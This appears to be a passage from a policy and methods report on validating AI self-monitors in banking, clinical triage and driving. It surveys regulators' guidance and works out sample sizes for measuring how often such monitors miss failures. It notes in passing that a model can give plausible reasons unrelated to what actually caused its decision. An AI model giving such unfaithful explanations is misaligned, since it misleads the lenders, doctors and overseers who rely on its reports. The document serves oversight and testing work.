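The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's decision-tree credit model but not the language models in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit. It may, however, cover a classifier that monitors one of these language models by converting the model's internal activity into a probability of failure, because the classifier is a statistical model and generates no text. A bank could then have guidance for validating its monitor but not for validating the language model it monitors.

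Banks don't have to follow SR 26-2, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Each bank has to use its own risk management to work out suitable controls for the tools SR 26-2 excludes. The regulators also plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests, monitors and challenges these systems.

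The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US administration's new term for AI, gives examiners a framework for asking such questions. Under the framework, a system's risk depends on the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, not on how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Riskier uses may call for more independent validation and more direct human oversight.

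Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank's monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This makes sense for self-monitoring too, because a monitor with a good AUROC can still miss the few failures that matter most. The OCC's framework lists testing, internal audit and independent challenge among the sources of evidence that controls keep working. But it is advice to examiners and creates no enforceable standard for banks.

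The advocacy group Better Markets thinks the OCC's AI guidance is too weak because it lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would be more useful than the explanations, because a model can give plausible reasons for a decision regardless of what caused it.

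State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026 their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

#### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI systems as medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so its ideas are not yet binding.

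Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach that is close to what a test of self-monitoring needs and is loosely based on how doctors qualify. The developer would first use benchmarks to test a device's knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records to a prospective clinical study. After approval, the developer might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of outputs, and look for declining performance.

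The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This trade would make it more important to know what the monitoring misses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the agency has been reluctant to make similar trades, even though earlier guidance allowed them. Lenz also objects that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how developers should set acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary, which they need to do before they can judge any test.

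Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, and that tests of the underlying model are not enough. So a provider's evidence about a general model's introspection wouldn't show how well the model reports errors inside a hospital product with its own instructions and safeguards.

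Formal rules may not come soon. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing advice. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising this guidance and drafting advice on generative AI.

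The FDA has authorised over 1,600 AI devices and has hired the patient-safety organisation ECRI to build a national system for tracking such devices in use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the system will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals. ECRI will be recruiting them until March 2027.

Among US rules, the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support comes closest to giving a model's reasons an official role. To decide how to treat such software, the agency considers whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A written explanation can help by giving the clinician a medical argument to check against the patient's record, whether or not the model reached its recommendation that way.

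#### Driving

Car regulators require self-checks more readily. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to check itself for failures and confirm that it is performing properly. For example, the system could check that its sensors have detected an object at the range the manufacturer declared. Engineers can verify that measurement, unlike a driving model's written reason for changing lanes.

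Two standards concern the wider evidence for a vehicle's safety. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated assumptions. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. Schubert and colleagues explain how developers can attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case to check whether they still hold on the road.

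A self-monitor could supply an indicator of whether a claim in a safety case still holds. Suppose the claim is that a car rarely plans a path into a pedestrian's way, and the indicator is the number of times the car's planned path contradicts its stated reason for choosing that path. The developer would have to show that this number rises when the claim becomes false, for example when the car overlooks more pedestrians in heavy rain.

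#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

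These requirements call for real outcomes, independent experts, tests or effective human control. A model's statement that its output is correct doesn't count as proof under any of them. The requirements don't seem to forbid self-monitoring as one control among several, but a bank or hospital would have to test it like any other control.

### A test programme

No regulator has set out a complete test for a self-monitor, but a reasonable one would have seven steps:

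1. Define a failure before looking at the monitor's scores, clearly enough that two reviewers usually agree. Until somebody settles a dispute like the one over ChatGPT Health's asthma advice, a monitor has no definite miss rate.
2. Collect failures that the model produces in normal work as well as ones that researchers plant. Planted failures come with exact labels and can cover dangers too rare to wait for. But the two kinds need separate miss rates, because a monitor can be good at catching one and poor at catching the other.
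3. Compare the monitor with the best available outside check, and count only the additional failures it catches at the same false alarm rate.
4. Calculate the miss rate for each important group, and for cases unlike those used to develop the monitor. A hospital might test a different specialty or a clinic that writes its notes differently.
5. Run the model and monitor silently beside the existing system, so that nobody acts on either.
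6. Test whether people, or the car, respond well to the alarms.
7. Repeat the test after every update to the model, its instructions or the monitor.

The developer also has to choose the alarm threshold before the final test, because trying 20 thresholds on the same failures and reporting the best result partly fits the monitor to the test.

### How many failures a test needs

A monitor that catches all of the first 20 failures sounds impressive, but one that misses 10% of failures would do this about 12% of the time. To see how much a perfect score proves, suppose that a monitor's true miss rate is m and that a test contains n unrelated failures. The chance of catching all of them is:

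(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would make a perfect score even less likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is approximately:

m ≈ 3 / n

With 300 failures and no misses, the upper limit is about 1%. If the monitor misses any, the test has to be larger.

| Misses in the test | Failures needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
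|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 5 | about 1,050 |

A monitor that misses 0.5% of failures, half the permitted rate, would probably fail a test that uses exactly 300 failures and allows no misses, because it has only a 22% chance of catching them all. If the test instead uses 1,050 failures and allows five misses, the monitor's chance of passing rises to about 57%.

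A hospital also has to find the failures. If one output in 1,000 fails, finding 300 failures means reviewing about 300,000 outputs. At five minutes each, the review would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person.

Reviewing only the alarms would save nearly all of this work but make the test useless, because every missed failure is among the outputs without an alarm. Reviewing all the alarms and a sample of the other outputs would save little work. If one output in 1,000 fails and the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, it misses fewer than one failure per 100,000 outputs. To show that with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged outputs without finding a failure.

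#### Ways to make the test smaller

A hospital could review cases where failures are more common, such as the model's advice for patients who returned to the emergency department within three days. If one in 50 of these outputs were a failure, reviewers would need to check about 15,000 outputs to find 300 failures. However, they would learn the miss rate only for errors followed by a quick return. They would not capture errors affecting patients who went to another hospital or became ill more slowly.

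The hospital could also accept a higher miss rate, depending on how much harm from unflagged outputs it can tolerate. If one output in 1,000 is harmful and the hospital wants fewer than one in 10,000 to be both harmful and unflagged, the monitor must miss fewer than 10% of failures. To show this, the monitor would have to catch 30 failures without a miss, and the hospital would need to review about 30,000 outputs to find that many. If the limit were 20%, a test with as many as five misses in 50 failures would be enough.

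Published monitors are far from the 1% target. Yu and colleagues' monitor missed two of nine unsafe plans with its best judge. A developer who sees a result like that doesn't need a test with 300 failures to learn that the monitor can't replace other checks.

#### Groups and repeated failures

A low overall miss rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. If 5% of patients belong to a group and the monitor misses 15% of failures in that group but 0.25% elsewhere, the overall rate is just under 1%, provided that failures are equally common in both. To show that the group's own rate is below 1%, the hospital needs another 300 failures from that group. It would have to review about 6 million randomly chosen outputs to find them, so it should sample more patients from the group instead.

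The calculation also assumes that the failures are unrelated. If a driving model overlooks the same parked truck in 30 consecutive plans, or a clinical assistant repeats one misunderstanding about a drug for 30 patients, that is closer to one failure than to 30. A test with 300 failures of only ten kinds can't support the 1% limit, because the monitor might miss every failure of a kind not in the test.

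### Silent trials

In a silent trial, or "shadow deployment" in the FDA's discussion paper, an AI system runs in a live workflow without affecting anyone's care. A hospital could test a clinical assistant and its monitor in this way:

1. The assistant processes each new patient's record, and the monitor scores its advice. The hospital stores both where the clinicians treating the patient can't see them.
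2. The clinicians treat the patient as usual.
3. Weeks later, reviewers compare the advice with the full record, including what happened to the patient. They don't see the monitor's scores, which might make them look harder at flagged advice.

The trial shows how often the model fails with real patients, and therefore how many alarms will be false at a given threshold. Exam questions can't show this, because the people who write them choose the mix of cases. The trial also exposes the monitor to missing test results, abbreviations and copied notes that a developer may not have thought to include in a test.

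But the record reflects the care the doctors gave, not the assistant's advice. If the assistant advised sending a patient home and the doctors kept the patient in, later tests may well show who was right. If the assistant recommended a scan that nobody ordered, reviewers may never know whether it would have helped. They would have to judge that advice by expert opinion, which makes the definition of failure even more important.

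Collecting enough evidence could also take too long. A hospital with 1,000 outputs a day would need 300 days to collect 300,000, and its provider might replace the model before then. Hospitals could pool their results, and ECRI's national system might eventually help. The results would only be comparable if the hospitals used the same version of the model with very similar instructions.

In a silent trial, the model would plan while a human drives the car. This is safe, but once the model's plan differs from what the driver does, nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had followed the model's plan. Engineers can only simulate it.

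### Testing the response to alarms

A silent trial can't show whether doctors would use the alarms well, because the doctors don't see them. To test this, the hospital could randomly assign doctors to review the assistant's advice with or without the monitor, then compare how much harmful advice each group stops.

Written cases would be safer than real patients for this test and would let researchers include enough failures. The cases need to include failures that the monitor misses, since doctors might overlook those more often once they are used to having a monitor. Harmful advice also needs to appear about as often as the assistant gives it, because doctors who see an error in every third case will probably stay more alert than doctors who see one a month.

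Suppose doctors without the monitor stop 50% of harmful advice, and the hospital hopes the monitor will raise this to 60%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 390 harmful outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more if each doctor reviews several of them, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. At a realistic error rate, the doctors would also have to read very many harmless outputs, so researchers may have to use a higher error rate in the trial and treat the result as optimistic.

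The comparison should also include doctors who use the best outside check. Otherwise the hospital might credit the self-monitor with an improvement that any reminder to look again would have produced.

### Repeating the test after an update

The hospital has to keep the original cases so that, after an update, it can run the new version on them and find out where that version fails. Rerunning the monitor on the old version's 300 failures isn't enough, because the new version may make different mistakes.

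Reusing a bank of test cases is much quicker than starting again if the hospital has recorded the right answer for each case. But the bank becomes less useful as treatments change or if developers use it to train the next version of the model, so the hospital has to add recent cases and keep some of them secret from the developers.

A hospital that rents a model also has to know when the model changes. Covington notes that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates from their model suppliers, for example through contracts and technical controls. Lenz points out that a generative AI device's performance may also shift without a discrete change, whereas current quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes a design.

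One option is to agree on the retest in advance. The FDA already lets manufacturers file a predetermined change control plan, which describes certain expected changes so that the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each one. For a device with a self-monitor, the plan could specify the retest, the highest acceptable miss rate, and the checks to restore if the monitor fails. Until the retest is complete, the hospital should return to the checks it used before relying on the monitor.

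### One use in each sector

The table compares the programme with the studies closest to three possible uses: the audit by Agarwal and colleagues for mortgages, the ChatGPT Health study and the follow-up by Fraile Navarro and colleagues for triage, and the work of Yu and colleagues for driving.

| Step | Mortgages: finding denials caused by the neighbourhood | Triage: catching advice to wait too long | Driving: catching unsafe plans from mismatched reasons |
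|---|---|---|---|
| Define the failure | Yes: the decision changes with the neighbourhood | Disputed for asthma and ketoacidosis | Yes: annotators judged hazards separately |
| Collect natural failures | Yes, using real applications | Partly: the models' own errors, but on written cases | Yes, but only nine in the main test |
| Compare with the best outside check | No | No | Partly: two simple checks |
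| Test groups and unfamiliar cases | Decisions only, not a monitor's misses | Advice only, not a monitor's misses | Partly: 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes |
| Run silently beside a live system | No | No | No: stored plans from a simulator |
| Test the response to alarms | No | No | No |
| Repeat after an update | No | Newer models' advice, but no monitor | No |

The empty steps show how much work a lender or hospital would have to do itself. They aren't a criticism of the mortgage and triage studies, which weren't designed to test a monitor.

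#### A mortgage model that reports hidden influences

Suppose a lender asks its model after every denial whether any irrelevant fact affected the decision. A failure is a denial that becomes an approval in at least three of five reruns when only an irrelevant fact changes. This is the easiest of the three uses to test, because a computer can find the failures without a reviewer.

In its worst New York group, Llama-3.1-8B showed about 77 extra denials in 373 applications. At that rate, fewer than 1,500 similar applications would produce 300 failures. If only one application in 500 changed, the lender would need 150,000 applications and 1.5 million runs, which would still be feasible.

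Because reruns already find these failures, self-reports would be useful mainly for finding facts that nobody thought to change. To test whether they can do this, one team could look for irrelevant facts that alter a lending model's decisions, such as an applicant's university or employer, and withhold half of them from the team that designs the self-report. The lender would then measure how often the model names a withheld fact that changed its decision. A fair-lending specialist and a different model would try to guess the same facts from the application. If either does as well with no more false alarms, the lender should use that reviewer instead of the self-report.

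The test should use complete files with credit scores and include applicants whom lenders approved. The mortgage audit lacked both. A silent trial would be fairly simple, because the lender could keep making decisions with its existing system while the new model processes copies of the applications. Loan officers would then review some of the denials with and without the self-reports, which would show whether the reports help them stop biased denials or merely reassure them.

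#### A triage assistant that flags its own advice

Here the hospital holds back any advice to wait if the assistant's explanation mentions an emergency or its confidence is low. A panel of emergency doctors would count a delay as a failure if it was unsafe given the information the assistant had at the time. The urgency scale needs an option for same-day care, which the ChatGPT Health study lacked.

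The outside check could combine limits on vital signs, such as oxygen and heart rate, with a triage nurse's ordinary assessment. It should also include a short program that searches the assistant's explanation for names of emergencies. Because it uses that explanation, the program is strictly another self-monitor, but it is so simple that a more elaborate self-monitor ought to outperform it.

If ten hospitals each handle 300 suitable patients a day, together they could collect 300,000 outputs in 100 days, but reviewing them at five minutes per output would take 25,000 hours. A more realistic first study might review 30,000 outputs and aim to show that the monitor's miss rate is below 10%. If one output in 1,000 fails, that study would include only about 30 failures, too few to learn much about the miss rate for individual groups of patients. The hospitals could add cases written so that only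 the patient's background changes. These would test whether the monitor treats such cases equally but wouldn't measure how often it misses real errors.

#### A driving monitor that compares the reason with the path

In the third use, the car slows down when its planned path contradicts its written reason. Yu and colleagues have already defined the failure, but had few unsafe plans to test on.

If a driving model produced one new kind of unsafe plan every 100 hours, collecting 300 would take 30,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 cars could do that in a month at ten hours a day, but at ten plans a second, it would produce more than a billion plans, too many for annotators to review. Engineers would have to use outside checks to find the unsafe ones, perhaps by searching for paths that come too close to another road user. If those checks and the monitor both overlook a pedestrian, the failure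 won't be included in the test, so the measured miss rate will be too low. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged plans would reveal some of these cases, but the sample would have to be very large.

The car's response to an alarm also needs testing. Engineers could trigger false alarms on a closed track, with a vehicle close behind, and check whether easing off the accelerator is safe. They would then need to repeat the test at motorway speeds and on wet roads.

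A new model can change the result even if it drives better. With Alpamayo 2 Edge, for example, any unsafe plan at a step where the model writes no reason would count as a miss.
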